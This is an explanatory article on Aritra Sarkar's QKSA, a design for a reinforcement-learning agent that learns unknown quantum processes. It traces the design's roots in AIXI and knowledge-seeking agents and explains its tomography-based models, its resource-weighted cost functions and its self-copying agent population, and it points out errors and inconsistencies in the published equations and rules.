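# QKSA: Aritra Sarkar's quantum knowledge-seeking agent

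## Universal agents, knowledge seeking and the origin of the proposal

QKSA (Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent) is a design for a reinforcement-learning agent that experiments on an unknown quantum process to build a model of it. Aritra Sarkar, a computer engineer at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), proposed it in July 2021 and revised it with colleagues over the following year. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. Most such programs learn in order to collect a reward, such as points in a game. QKSA instead values an action by how much the result should change its model.

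Despite its name, QKSA is a classical agent in a quantum environment. This is one of four combinations in reinforcement learning, where the agent and the environment can each be classical or quantum. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), a review of the field, takes this classification from earlier work by Dunjko and colleagues. Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels (2023), in *QKSA*, describe a population of classical agents and do not assume that the agents can run quantum computations to judge the complexity of their models. The review keeps the term "quantum reinforcement learning" for quantum agents, whereas Sarkar, Al-Ars and colleagues (2021), in *QKSA*, count their design among quantum reinforcement-learning models.

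The design descends from a line of theory about ideal agents, which begins with a very bare picture of what an agent does.

### Actions, percepts and Solomonoff's prior

At each time step t, the agent sends the environment an action, a_t, and the environment returns a percept, e_t. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In this framework, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. For QKSA, the environment is an unknown quantum process and the percept is a measurement outcome.

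Practical reinforcement learning usually makes strong assumptions, such as that the agent sees the full state of the world and that only the current state matters for what comes next. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes a field that drops these assumptions and studies optimal behaviour under as few assumptions as possible. An agent in that position needs a way to weigh an enormous number of hypotheses about its environment.

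Ray Solomonoff supplied one in 1964. Treat every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from, and give a program of length l bits the weight 2^-l. The weight that a string of data x receives is then the sum over all programs whose output begins with x, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

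Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p. One can read M(x) as the chance that U's output begins with x when coin flips supply its program. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both reproduce the data, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. Each program stays in the sum until it makes a wrong prediction.

The choice of programming language has a limited effect, because translating from one universal language to another changes program lengths by at most a constant. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, predictions based on the prior M converge quickly to the right ones. Leike and Hutter quote a bound under which, if a predictor that knows the true distribution makes E expected errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E. But no computer can evaluate M exactly.

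### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, also acts: it is the ideal agent that maximises expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. Its choice at time t is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k\right] \sum_{p\,:\,U(p;\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-l(p)}$$

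This is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program p that, when fed the actions a_1 to a_m, outputs exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m, and it adds up their weights 2^-l(p). The result says how plausible that whole course of events is. The bracket holds the rewards r_k along the way, each multiplied by a discount γ_k so that distant rewards count for less. The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. A sum over percepts averages over what the environment might do, and a maximum over actions assumes that the agent will do the best thing available when it gets there. The limit pushes the planning horizon m outwards without end. (The version that Sarkar and colleagues print matches programs only against percepts before step k. The match has to cover the imagined future percepts too, or the plan would give them no probabilities.)

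Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 80% and 20%. If action A gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, and action B gives 0.5 under both, an agent looking one step ahead values A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, so it takes A. The agent needs no separate learning rule, because once the real percept arrives, the program that predicted a different one no longer matches the history and drops out of the last sum.

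If finding out which program is right in the same toy case instead meant giving up reward now, AIXI would explore only when it expected a large enough discounted return under its current beliefs. Leike and Hutter argue that this makes AIXI explore too little, with consequences for its optimality.

### Knowledge in place of reward

Laurent Orseau objected to AIXI partly because somebody has to define its rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) calls this person a "teacher" and concludes that AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. He proposes a knowledge-seeking agent instead, whose goal is to explore its whole world optimally. This requires only a small formal change, which replaces the reward r_k in AIXI's equation with a utility that the agent computes from its own history. The planning stays the same.

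A reward-seeking agent must keep choosing between exploiting what it knows and exploring for something better. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this dilemma because, as Orseau put it in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, "exploration is exploitation". Orseau also preferred knowledge because an agent that can tamper with its own inputs can fake rewards but not knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would plant. Orseau was "not 100% sure" but suspected that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

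The agent's designer no longer picks a reward but still makes arbitrary choices about the set of hypotheses and their starting weights. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis that implements these agents, calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". QKSA differs from AIXI in both choices.

### Noise and the known coin

Orseau's 2011 agent, the first attempt at measuring knowledge, seeks entropy. One version, Shannon-KSA, receives the utility −log ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability that the agent gives to percept e, averaged over all its hypotheses according to their weights. The utility is therefore higher for more surprising percepts. This works in a deterministic world, where only ignorance can make a percept surprising, but it fails in a world with real randomness. Orseau told Muehlhauser that such an agent might stare at a detuned television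 forever.

The entropy-seeking agent can gain utility forever by tossing a coin it already knows to be fair. Each outcome has probability one half, so every toss yields one bit of surprise. Yet the agent learns nothing, because no outcome can change its beliefs about the coin.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with KL-KSA, the agent that QKSA generalises. The letters KL stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL-KSA's utility is the entropy of its beliefs before the percept minus the entropy after it:

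$$u(e_t) = \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid \text{history before } e_t) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid \text{history including } e_t)$$

Here w is the set of weights the agent gives to its hypotheses, and Ent is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain and large when it is undecided. Flipping the known coin does not change w, so the flip has zero value to the agent.

Suppose the agent can also toss a second coin, which is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Its beliefs about that coin start with an entropy of 1 bit. Heads has probability 0.75 and makes the odds two to one that the coin is two-headed, an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Tails has probability 0.25 and proves the coin is fair, so the entropy falls to zero. The average entropy after the toss is 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is 0.31 bits, and KL-KSA tosses this coin. Shannon-KSA prefers the coin it knows is fair, because the average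 surprise from tossing it is 1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits for the second coin. Aslanides saw the same contrast in a simulated grid with a source of noise, where the entropy-seeking agents fixated on the noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally.

The expected gain can be put another way, which explains the agent's name. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that ν gave to the percept divided by the probability that the whole mixture gave to it. Substituting this into the difference of entropies and averaging over percepts gives

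$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\,\log\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

So the agent looks for experiments on which its hypotheses' predictions differ from their average. A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is the expected gain. A single percept can still leave the agent less certain. If it is 90% sure that a coin is fair and 10% sure that it is two-headed, a toss that lands heads raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, although a toss lowers it on average.

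Sarkar and colleagues print the two entropy terms in the reverse order, as entropy after minus entropy before. An agent that maximised that quantity would seek to become more uncertain. It would value the doubtful coin at −0.31 bits and the known coin at zero, so it would avoid the only experiment it could learn from. Leike and Hutter restate the 2013 definition as the expected logarithm of ν over ξ, the same ratio as in the formula above, which equals entropy before minus entropy after. Aslanides and colleagues also put the earlier entropy first. The reversed order appears on the demonstration website for *AIXIjs*, the software from Aslanides's thesis, next to an AIXI equation in almost the same notation as the one in the QKSA paper, so the error may have come from there. The error does not affect QKSA itself, whose utility is a distance between two successive models.

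KL-KSA's goal also differs from accurate prediction. An agent designed only to predict accurately could enter a trap where every observation is the same and predict perfectly from then on. KL-KSA assigns no value to entering the trap because there is nothing to learn there.

### Qubits and density matrices

Quantum experiments are full of known coins. The simplest quantum system is the qubit, which yields one of two outcomes, 0 or 1, when somebody measures it. Even a complete description of a qubit generally gives only the odds of each outcome, so an agent that mistakes noise for information would be badly out of place. There is a further complication. One can measure a qubit in many different ways, and the odds depend on which measurement one picks. The density matrix, usually written ρ, holds the odds for all of them. Each outcome m has a matrix M_m of its own, and its probability is Pr(m)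 = Tr(M_m ρ), where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Compare two qubits:

$$\rho_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \rho_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Qubit A is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Qubit B is in state 0 or state 1, chosen by a fair coin. In the standard measurement, the matrix for outcome 0 has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the probability of 0 is the top left entry of ρ, which is one half for both qubits. Standard measurements therefore can't tell them apart, however many are made. A measurement with outcomes "plus" and "minus" can, because its probabilities also depend on the off-diagonal entries of ρ, where the two qubits differ. Its matrix for "plus" equals ρ_A, and multiplying out gives a probability of 1 for qubit A and one half for qubit B.

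Sarkar and colleagues argue from this richer structure that KL-KSA "cannot intrinsically interpret quantum information", and they replace its probability distributions with density matrices. The word "intrinsically" matters because the outcomes of any fixed measurement have ordinary probabilities, so KL-KSA could treat each measurement as a separate action. A density matrix is far more compact, because for one qubit three real numbers determine the outcome probabilities of every possible measurement. QKSA has to learn a quantum process, a rule that turns input density matrices into output density matrices, rather than a single state. It does so through process tomography, with a larger density matrix called the Choi matrix as its model.

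### Publication history

Sarkar and colleagues developed the proposal over four texts. Sarkar's preprint *QKSA*, dated 3 July 2021, set out the motivation, the core thesis and a baseline framework, combining universal AI with genetic programming and constructor theory, an approach to physics. On 7 December, Sarkar, Zaid Al-Ars, Harshitta Gandhi and Koen Bertels superseded it with a second preprint, in which they called QKSA the first quantum framework to resemble the classical universal agents. Sarkar's 2022 doctoral thesis at TU Delft, *Applications of Quantum Computation and Algorithmic Information*, presented the agent as the last of three use cases, after genome sequencing and using quantum computers to estimate algorithmic information. The fourth text is a ten-page paper by Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels for the AGI 2022 conference, which Springer published in 2023.

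In the conference paper, Sarkar and colleagues trace the work to Jürgen Schmidhuber's old suggestion that universal AI systems might one day serve as autonomous scientists by improving themselves. They also connect it to Markus Müller's programme in the foundations of physics, in which he tries to recover quantum mechanics from algorithmic information and the states of an observer. QKSA is supposed to add to that programme an observer who acts and has limited computing resources. The conference paper refers readers to the thesis for a fuller description, but it gives the latest compact statement of the design and its equations, so the following sections use its description of QKSA.

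## How the agent models a quantum process and chooses a measurement

The quantum process that QKSA has to learn, also called a channel, might be one step of a quantum computation or the noise that affects an idle qubit. A channel turns input states into output states, and it has to be linear, meaning that if the input is a coin-flip mixture of two states, the output is the same mixture of their two outputs. It also has to produce valid density matrices even when the input qubit is entangled with another, so that separate descriptions of the two qubits can't capture their joint state. Twelve real numbers fully specify such a process on a single qubit, compared with three for a single-qubit state.

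An agent that tests a process only on the inputs 0 and 1 can miss most of this. For example, a process that leaves a qubit unchanged and one called dephasing, which sets the off-diagonal entries of the qubit's density matrix to zero, both return 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. But given qubit A from the previous section, the equal superposition, the first process returns A while dephasing returns B, the coin flip. To tell the two processes apart, the agent has to vary its inputs or use a special one.

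### The Choi matrix and tomography

The special input is one half of a maximally entangled pair. Send one qubit of the pair through the process, leave the other alone, and the density matrix of the resulting pair is the Choi matrix. For a process Φ on n qubits it is

$$\rho_{\text{Choi}} = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i,j} |i\rangle\langle j| \otimes \Phi(|i\rangle\langle j|)$$

Here |i⟩⟨j| is the matrix with a single 1 in row i, column j, and zeros elsewhere. The formula therefore describes a table of blocks, in which block (i, j) records what Φ does to that matrix. For the two processes above, the tables are

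$$\rho_{\text{idle}} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \rho_{\text{dephasing}} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

They differ in two corners, which is where the lost off-diagonal entries would be. A Choi matrix describes its process completely, because it yields the output for any input:

$$\rho_{\text{out}} = 2^n\,\mathrm{Tr}_1\!\left[(\rho_{\text{in}}^{T} \otimes I)\,\rho_{\text{Choi}}\right]$$

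The T swaps rows and columns, I is the identity matrix, and Tr₁ sums out the qubits that did not go through the process. (Sarkar and colleagues leave out the factor 2^n, which the formula needs when the Choi matrix is a proper density matrix.)

Process tomography estimates the Choi matrix from many trials, because each measurement returns only one random outcome and disturbs the state. In the standard method, the experimenter prepares several inputs, estimates the output state for each and solves for the process. In entanglement-assisted tomography, the experimenter prepares the same entangled pair every time and estimates the Choi matrix directly, as one would estimate any other state. This takes twice as many qubits, but Sarkar and colleagues, who use it in their proof of concept, say it needs fewer trials overall because the input is fixed. Their design also allows other methods, such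 as shadow tomography, which extracts selected properties of a process from relatively few measurements.

In QKSA, an action is a choice of which input to prepare and which measurement to make. In entanglement-assisted tomography, the agent chooses only the measurement. For a one-qubit process, a common scheme measures each of the two entangled qubits along one of three axes, which gives nine possible actions. The percept is a pair of bits. The model is the Choi matrix that a tomography algorithm computes from the history. Before any trials, it is the maximally mixed matrix, which makes all four pairs of bits equally likely. The user supplies the environment as a circuit in Qiskit, a software kit for quantum programming, and the circuit resets after each trial.

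### Three changes to the equation

KL-KSA chooses actions with AIXI's equation but replaces reward with the expected drop in the entropy of its beliefs. Sarkar and colleagues change three things.

QKSA uses tomography algorithms where AIXI uses arbitrary programs. Each program in AIXI's sum is a hypothesis that one wrong percept eliminates. A tomography algorithm produces hypotheses in the form of Choi matrices, from which the agent gets probabilities. No single outcome can refute the algorithm, because it produces a different matrix after a surprising percept.

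QKSA weights each algorithm p by 2^-c(p) instead of 2^-l(p), where l(p) is the program's length and c(p) is a cost that the agent computes from the resources p uses. Algorithms with a lower cost therefore get more weight. The cost formula itself evolves.

QKSA replaces information gain with a distance between successive Choi matrices. If ρ_t is the current model and ρ′_{t+1} is the model the agent would have after a possible percept e′, the predicted utility of that percept is Δ(ρ′_{t+1}, ρ_t), where Δ is a distance measure the user picks.

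The full equation keeps AIXI's alternating sums and maxima over future steps. With a horizon of one step, it shrinks to

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e'_t}\lambda_{e'_t}\,\Delta(\rho'_{t+1},\rho_t)\sum_{\substack{p\,:\,U(p;\,h_t)=\rho_t\\ U(p;\,\rho_t;\,a_t;\,e'_t)=\lambda_{e'_t}}}2^{-c(p)}$$

where h_t is the history and λ is the probability of the percept e′. The two conditions under the last sum say that algorithm p turns the history into the model ρ_t and that the model gives e′ the probability λ.

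Sarkar and colleagues justify the short horizon on the grounds that the circuit is reset between trials, so nothing the agent does in one trial affects the circuit in the next. But the agent's model carries over, so the agent could in principle learn more from a planned series of measurements than from choosing the best single measurement each time.

One round of learning goes as follows:

1. Each tomography algorithm in the pool reconstructs a Choi matrix from the history, and the agent estimates what the reconstruction cost.
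2. For every available action, the matrix gives the probability of each possible outcome.
3. For every outcome, the algorithm works out what its matrix would become if that outcome occurred.
4. The agent measures the distance from the present matrix to each of these, and averages the distances using the outcome probabilities.
5. It multiplies the average by 2^-c(p) and takes the action with the highest result.
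6. It performs the measurement, adds the real outcome to the history, updates the model and records how far the model in fact moved.

Some written descriptions of the utility don't match the equation. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Sarkar defines the utility as a distance between the predicted and the perceived environment, and a passage of the December 2021 preprint similarly compares the predicted update with the actual one. An agent can't use that quantity to choose an action, because it learns the actual update only afterwards. The equation compares the predicted update with the current model, and the agent can make that comparison before it acts.

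For Δ, the implementation offers trace distance, Bures distance, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, KL divergence and Hamming distance, and users can add their own. Trace distance has the most direct meaning because it determines how well the best possible measurement can tell two density matrices apart. It is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of their difference. The idle and dephasing matrices above are 0.5 apart, so someone who receives one of the two at random and measures it once can identify it correctly at most 75% of the time. Bures distance depends on the overlap of two states, and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm adds up squared differences between entries. Sarkar and colleagues plan to add further options, including the diamond distance, which compares two processes on whichever input best separates them, and quantum relative entropy, the quantum counterpart of KL divergence.

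QKSA would still differ from KL-KSA if it used KL divergence as Δ. KL-KSA's utility depends on how its confidence is spread over many hypotheses. In QKSA, a tomography algorithm of the kind in the equation returns one best estimate, and the utility is the distance that this estimate moves. The estimate is a matrix that doesn't include how confident the agent should be in it.

### Two problems in the notation

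Sarkar and colleagues call λ a probability in both the preprint and the conference paper, but they write λ ∈ {0,1}, which allows only the values 0 and 1. They almost certainly mean the whole interval from 0 to 1, because otherwise the agent could not represent a fair coin and the averaging in step 4 would be pointless. The preprint has a similar slip for the planning horizon, which it writes as {1,∞} although its explanation allows any number of steps.

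The order of the sums is a more serious matter. The utility Δ(ρ′_{t+1}, ρ_t) stands to the left of the sum over algorithms, as if all of them shared a single model. But each algorithm produces its own ρ_t, its own prediction ρ′_{t+1} and its own probabilities, so outside the sum these symbols have no definite value. The natural repair is to move everything inside:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{p}2^{-c(p)}\sum_{e'_t}\lambda^{p}_{e'_t}\,\Delta(\rho'^{\,p}_{t+1},\rho^{\,p}_t)$$

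This version is a mixture similar to AIXI's, in which every algorithm contributes to the choice of every action. In the preprint's flowchart, the agent instead finds the best action for each algorithm separately, multiplies its utility by 2^-c(p), selects one algorithm based on the results, and performs that algorithm's action.

The two readings can lead the agent to choose different actions. Suppose one algorithm uses few resources and has weight 1/2, while another uses more and has weight 1/4. The first predicts that its model will move by 0.10 under action A and 0.08 under action B, and the second predicts 0.02 and 0.12. The mixture gives A a value of 0.055 and B a value of 0.070, so the agent picks B. In the flowchart's procedure, the first algorithm's best score is 0.050, for A, and the second's is 0.030, for B, so the agent picks A. The flowchart's selection box also has "min" where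 the accompanying text has the maximum. Taken literally, "min" would favour an algorithm that uses many resources and predicts little change in its model.

### What movement measures

A much simpler estimator than tomography shows how a distance-based utility behaves. The example and the conclusions from it are not in the QKSA papers. Suppose the agent repeats one measurement with outcomes 0 and 1, and its model is just the fraction of zeros so far. After 4 trials with 3 zeros, the estimate is 0.75. Another 0 would raise it to 4/5, a movement of 0.05, and a 1 would lower it to 3/5, a movement of 0.15. By the agent's own estimate, these have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the expected movement is

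$$0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.075$$

For an estimate p after n trials, the same calculation gives an expected movement of 2p(1−p)/(n+1). If p is still 0.75 after 400 trials, that is about 0.0009. These movements are also trace distances if we write the estimate as a density matrix with p and 1−p on its diagonal.

The movement shrinks because n grows, whether or not the estimate is accurate. If a bug records one in five of the 1s as a 0, and the true probability of a 0 is 0.5, the estimate will settle near 0.6. After 400 trials, the expected movement will be about 0.001. The agent's utility would approach zero, as it would with a correct estimator. A small utility therefore shows only that new data barely change the model, not that the model is right. KL-KSA can go wrong in a similar way if all its hypotheses are false, but its theory allows for a very wide class of hypotheses,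 while QKSA has only the methods in its pool.

The formula also contains the factor p(1−p), which is largest for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. After the same number of trials, the agent therefore prefers the measurement with more random results. At n = 100, the formula gives 0.0050 for the next toss of a coin with p = 0.5 and only 0.0018 for a coin with p = 0.9. Information gain, by contrast, is about the same for both coins. If a learner starts with a smooth prior over a coin's bias, the information gain from one more toss is about 1/(2n) nats when n is large.

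This mildly reintroduces the attraction to noise that KL-KSA was built to avoid. The attraction is partly justified, because the estimate for a fair coin has a larger sampling error and needs more trials to pin down. It also normally fades as n grows, whereas the entropy-seeking agent gets a full bit from a fair coin on every toss. But QKSA keeps only a limited window of recent trials, to save memory. Once a window of W trials is full, each new outcome replaces the oldest, and the estimate moves by 1/W whenever the two differ. The expected movement then stays at 2p(1−p)/W, so an agent that used this estimator with a full window would still value tossing a coin it had already tossed a million times.

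### Why only tomography

Searching all programs is infeasible, which alone justifies starting from a short list. Sarkar and colleagues add a theoretical argument in the preprint. Individual quantum outcomes are random, so a good predictor has to produce probabilities, which requires simulating the process. When the process is unknown, quantum process tomography (QPT) is the general way to find out what to simulate. They conclude that an agent using Solomonoff induction in a quantum world "would converge to a QPT algorithm as the best predictor". On this view, starting from a short list just saves the agent a search whose result its designers already know.

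The argument is plausible for a process with no short description, but weaker for a simple one, such as a standard logic gate. A program with that gate written into it makes no estimation errors, while a tomography program keeps making small ones, so with enough data Solomonoff's weighting would favour the program with the gate. Sarkar and colleagues accept that one can write such a dedicated model when the dynamics are known. Solomonoff's sum includes all these models from the start, so nobody has to know which is right.

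The idea of applying Solomonoff induction to quantum physics comes from Markus Müller. *Law without law* (Müller 2017, published in *Quantum* in 2020) drops the assumption of an external world. It starts from an observer's state, a string of bits that holds everything the observer currently remembers and perceives. A single postulate uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to assign a chance to each possible next state, so a state is more likely if it has a short description given the present one. These chances are meant to be objective, whereas AIXI uses the same mathematics to describe an agent's beliefs. For example, an insect walking towards the edge of a table has a high chance of falling even if it is too simple to expect anything. Müller proves that in the long run such observers will see what looks like an external world with simple, probabilistic laws.

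Sarkar and colleagues present QKSA as a modification of Müller's "reconstruction of quantum mechanics", but that phrase overstates what Müller's paper, *Law without law*, derives. A reconstruction derives the whole mathematical formalism of quantum theory from a few principles. *Law without law* cites several reconstructions from other papers, including one by Masanes and Müller from 2011, but its own results concern two features of quantum theory. The first is the violation of Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly the results of two distant experiments can correlate if only shared classical randomness connects them. The second is that these correlations can't carry messages.

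Even these need an extra assumption, that an observer's state can lose information and return exactly to what it was. Müller imagines an observer, Alice, whose experiment sometimes gives no result and returns her to her earlier state. The chances of what she sees next depend only on her present state, so for her the failed run never happened and the experiment starts again. In his example, this filters out half of the runs, and a standard measure of correlation reaches 4, where classical physics allows at most 2 and quantum theory about 2.83. Something else would therefore have to explain why correlations in nature don't exceed about 2.83.

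Müller writes that the derivation contains "a fair amount of speculation and handwaving" and leaves open whether the exact structure of quantum theory follows from the approach. In the abstract of the 2019 preprint, he says that the theory "predicts" the two phenomena, but in the journal version he writes only that they "might be understood as consequences". *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, since revised to cover work from 2026), a later assessment of the programme, adds that the programme's probabilities are not by definition those of quantum measurement.

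QKSA adds choice to Müller's picture. Müller's observers passively follow a random walk from state to state, and he treats their decisions as free only for practical purposes. Sarkar and colleagues want a "participatory observer", an idea from the physicist John Wheeler, who held that an observer's questions to nature help shape what they observe. The QKSA agent participates by choosing the input and measurement. Until it has learned the process, its next percept depends on that choice and on the part of the process it does not yet know. The agent does not need Müller's theory to work, and it can't supply the missing derivation, because every model it can form is already a Choi matrix.

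## How resource costs and self-copying select the method, and what the test showed

AIXI weighs each program by its length. Because no computer can search programs of every length, practical versions usually limit both the length of the programs they consider and the computing time per step. In the conference paper, Sarkar and colleagues criticize these limits for three reasons. First, they are arbitrary, because they depend on the computer at hand and there is no good way to choose them for a given problem. Second, they cut off sharply. With a 10-second limit, a program that needs 9.9 seconds keeps its full weight, while a better one that needs 10.1 seconds is excluded. Third, they don't account for trade-offs between resources. For example, a program can often run faster by storing results in memory instead of recalculating them.

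### Five costs in place of two

QKSA estimates five costs for each tomography algorithm. Sarkar and colleagues call these costs the LEAST metrics, after the initials of the five costs. The December 2021 preprint explains how the agent would estimate them.

| Metric | What it counts | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Size of the program | Number of bits in the code, or a tighter figure from compressing it |
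| Energy | Energy needed to run it | No settled method; possibly the computer's energy consumption |
| Approximation | Error from the program's own shortcuts, such as rounding | Inspection of the code |
| Space | Working memory, usually including the stored history | Memory use during a run |
| Time | Running time until the program gives its output | Timing while the agent works out its best action |

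Energy is the weakest of the five resource measures. Sarkar and colleagues write that research on it is scarce, especially for programs in high-level languages such as Python. Measuring the computer's energy use would also add little if the computer draws roughly constant power, because energy is then proportional to time. The length estimate depends heavily on whether it includes libraries, because the agent measures length on Python code, and a few lines of Python can call a very large library.

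The agent uses these five numbers twice. First, it discards any algorithm that exceeds the maximum for even one of them. Then, for each remaining algorithm, it feeds the numbers into the cost function, which returns a single cost, c(p), that replaces program length in the agent's weighting.

The cost function resolves the complaint about trade-offs, because an algorithm can now make up for a long running time by using little memory. But the maxima are hard limits of the kind that Sarkar and colleagues criticise, and the user has to set five of them instead of two. An algorithm slightly over the time limit is still excluded, however well it does on the other measures. Sarkar and colleagues say the limits could evolve too, so that a population of agents adjusts to the computer it runs on, but in the default setup they stay fixed.

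### The cost function

Sarkar and colleagues argue that there is no single right formula for trading one resource against another, and that there may never be one. Their example is a physicist who uses Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's wherever the approximation is good enough. Other researchers have proposed particular formulas, such as Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. QKSA starts with some formula and lets it mutate.

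The agent stores the formula as a tree. The leaves are LEAST metrics or constants, and each branching point is an operation such as addition, multiplication, square root or logarithm. Levin's formula would be a small tree with an addition at the top, length on one branch, and the logarithm of time on the other. A mutation can change a number in the tree or the tree's structure. Replacing the logarithm with a square root makes the formula penalize slow programs much more. For two algorithms of equal length that run for 4 and 64 seconds, the base-2 logarithms are 2 and 6, so the faster one gets 16 times the weight. The square roots are 2 and 8, so with that formula it gets 64 times the weight.

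The cost then competes with how much the agent expects to learn. Say that method A has a predicted utility of 0.30 and a cost of 3, while method B has a predicted utility of 0.80 and a cost of 5. Their scores are

$$0.30 \times 2^{-3} = 0.0375 \qquad 0.80 \times 2^{-5} = 0.025$$

so the agent uses method A. Now a mutation halves both costs, to 1.5 and 2.5. The scores become about 0.106 and 0.141, and the agent switches to method B. Neither method has become any faster or smaller, and A is still the cheaper one.

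The switch happens because the cost is an exponent. Each extra unit of cost cancels a doubling of predicted utility, so the scale of the cost formula determines how much learning the agent will give up to save resources. A badly scaled formula can make differences in utility irrelevant. For example, if the cost were the program's length in bits, an extra 13 characters of Python would add about 100 to the cost and divide the score by roughly 10^30. Evolution therefore has to find a sensible scale as well as a sensible formula. It could also produce a formula that omits time or memory, since the published description does not require every metric to appear in the tree.

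### The quine and the hypervisor

The agent has to reproduce to pass on its cost function, so Sarkar and colleagues build it as a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. A quine usually stores a description of the rest of the program and uses it twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to copy. This avoids having to store the program's full text, which would have to contain itself endlessly. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that any program can be rewritten to output its own source code alongside its ordinary job, which for QKSA is learning about the quantum process.

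When the agent reproduces, it writes a copy of its own Python file with a mutation in the cost function, and the parent keeps running. Sarkar and colleagues borrow this technique from genetic programming, which often also swaps pieces of code between two parents, but each QKSA agent has only one parent.

A separate program, the hypervisor, manages the population. It starts a first agent, the "seed", and runs all active agents in parallel or in turns. New agents wait in a list until the computer has room for them. The agents share an environment, though each could measure a different part of it. An agent stops when it meets the conditions for dying, reaches a maximum lifetime or uses up its allowed number of copies. The user can stop the whole population by hand.

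Sarkar and colleagues say that this arrangement makes QKSA "a recursive self-improving system", and Sarkar uses a similar label in the abstract of his thesis. Recursive self-improvement usually means that a system gets better at improving itself, so that each gain makes the next one easier. QKSA's default setup doesn't do this, because a child differs from its parent only in its cost function. It has the same tomography methods, distance measure and mutation procedure, so even a child with an excellent cost function is no better than its parent at producing improvements. The agents also can't write new tomography methods, so evolution can at best choose well from the pool the user supplied. "Evolutionary tuning" would be a more accurate name, and Sarkar and colleagues themselves describe the genetic programming as a way to tune hyper-parameters, the settings that a learning program does not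 learn for itself.

### Conflicting rules for reproduction and death

In the July 2021 preprint, Sarkar gave the general idea that an agent's fitness, which depends on how well its model explains and predicts the environment, determines how many copies there are and which agents survive. The December preprint turns this idea into rules, but the versions it gives in several places are inconsistent.

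The list of definitions introduces a quantity called knowledge,

$$K_t = u'_t - u_t$$

where u′ is how far the agent predicted its model would move and u is how far the model in fact moved. The agent reproduces if K_t is below a threshold K_R and dies if K_t is below another threshold, K_D.

A later list of steps for the "evolutionary phase" instead uses the return, defined as the sum of the predicted movements, weighted by their probabilities. The agent reproduces if the return is below a threshold and dies if it is above a threshold. This reverses the earlier rule, under which the agent died if the value was low.

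The description of the agent's policy gives yet another procedure. The agent checks its fitness only when its utility falls below a threshold. It then reproduces if it is fit and halts if it is not. The check again uses the "return", which here means the difference between the predicted and actual movements.

Two invented agents show how much this matters. The first has just started. It predicted a movement of 0.10, and its model moved by 0.25. The second has stabilized, and its predicted and actual movements are both 0.001. The preprint gives no values for the thresholds, so this example sets K_R to 0.01 and K_D to −0.05. For the other two rules, it treats values below 0.01 as "low" and values above 0.05 as "high".

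| Rule | New agent | Settled agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | Meets the conditions for both reproducing and dying | Reproduces |
| Evolutionary phase | Dies | Reproduces |
| Policy description | Keeps learning | Reproduces, if a difference of zero counts as fit |

A model usually changes most at the beginning, so the rules in the first two rows could remove agents just when they are learning fastest. Only the policy description gives a workable procedure, but it conflicts with another passage, which also appears in the conference paper. In that passage, an agent reproduces once it has either learned the environment or completely failed to learn it. Under the policy description, an agent that fails should halt without reproducing.

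Even in the workable version, an agent that has settled on a wrong model can predict its own tiny movements as accurately as one that has settled on the right model, so both would pass the fitness check.

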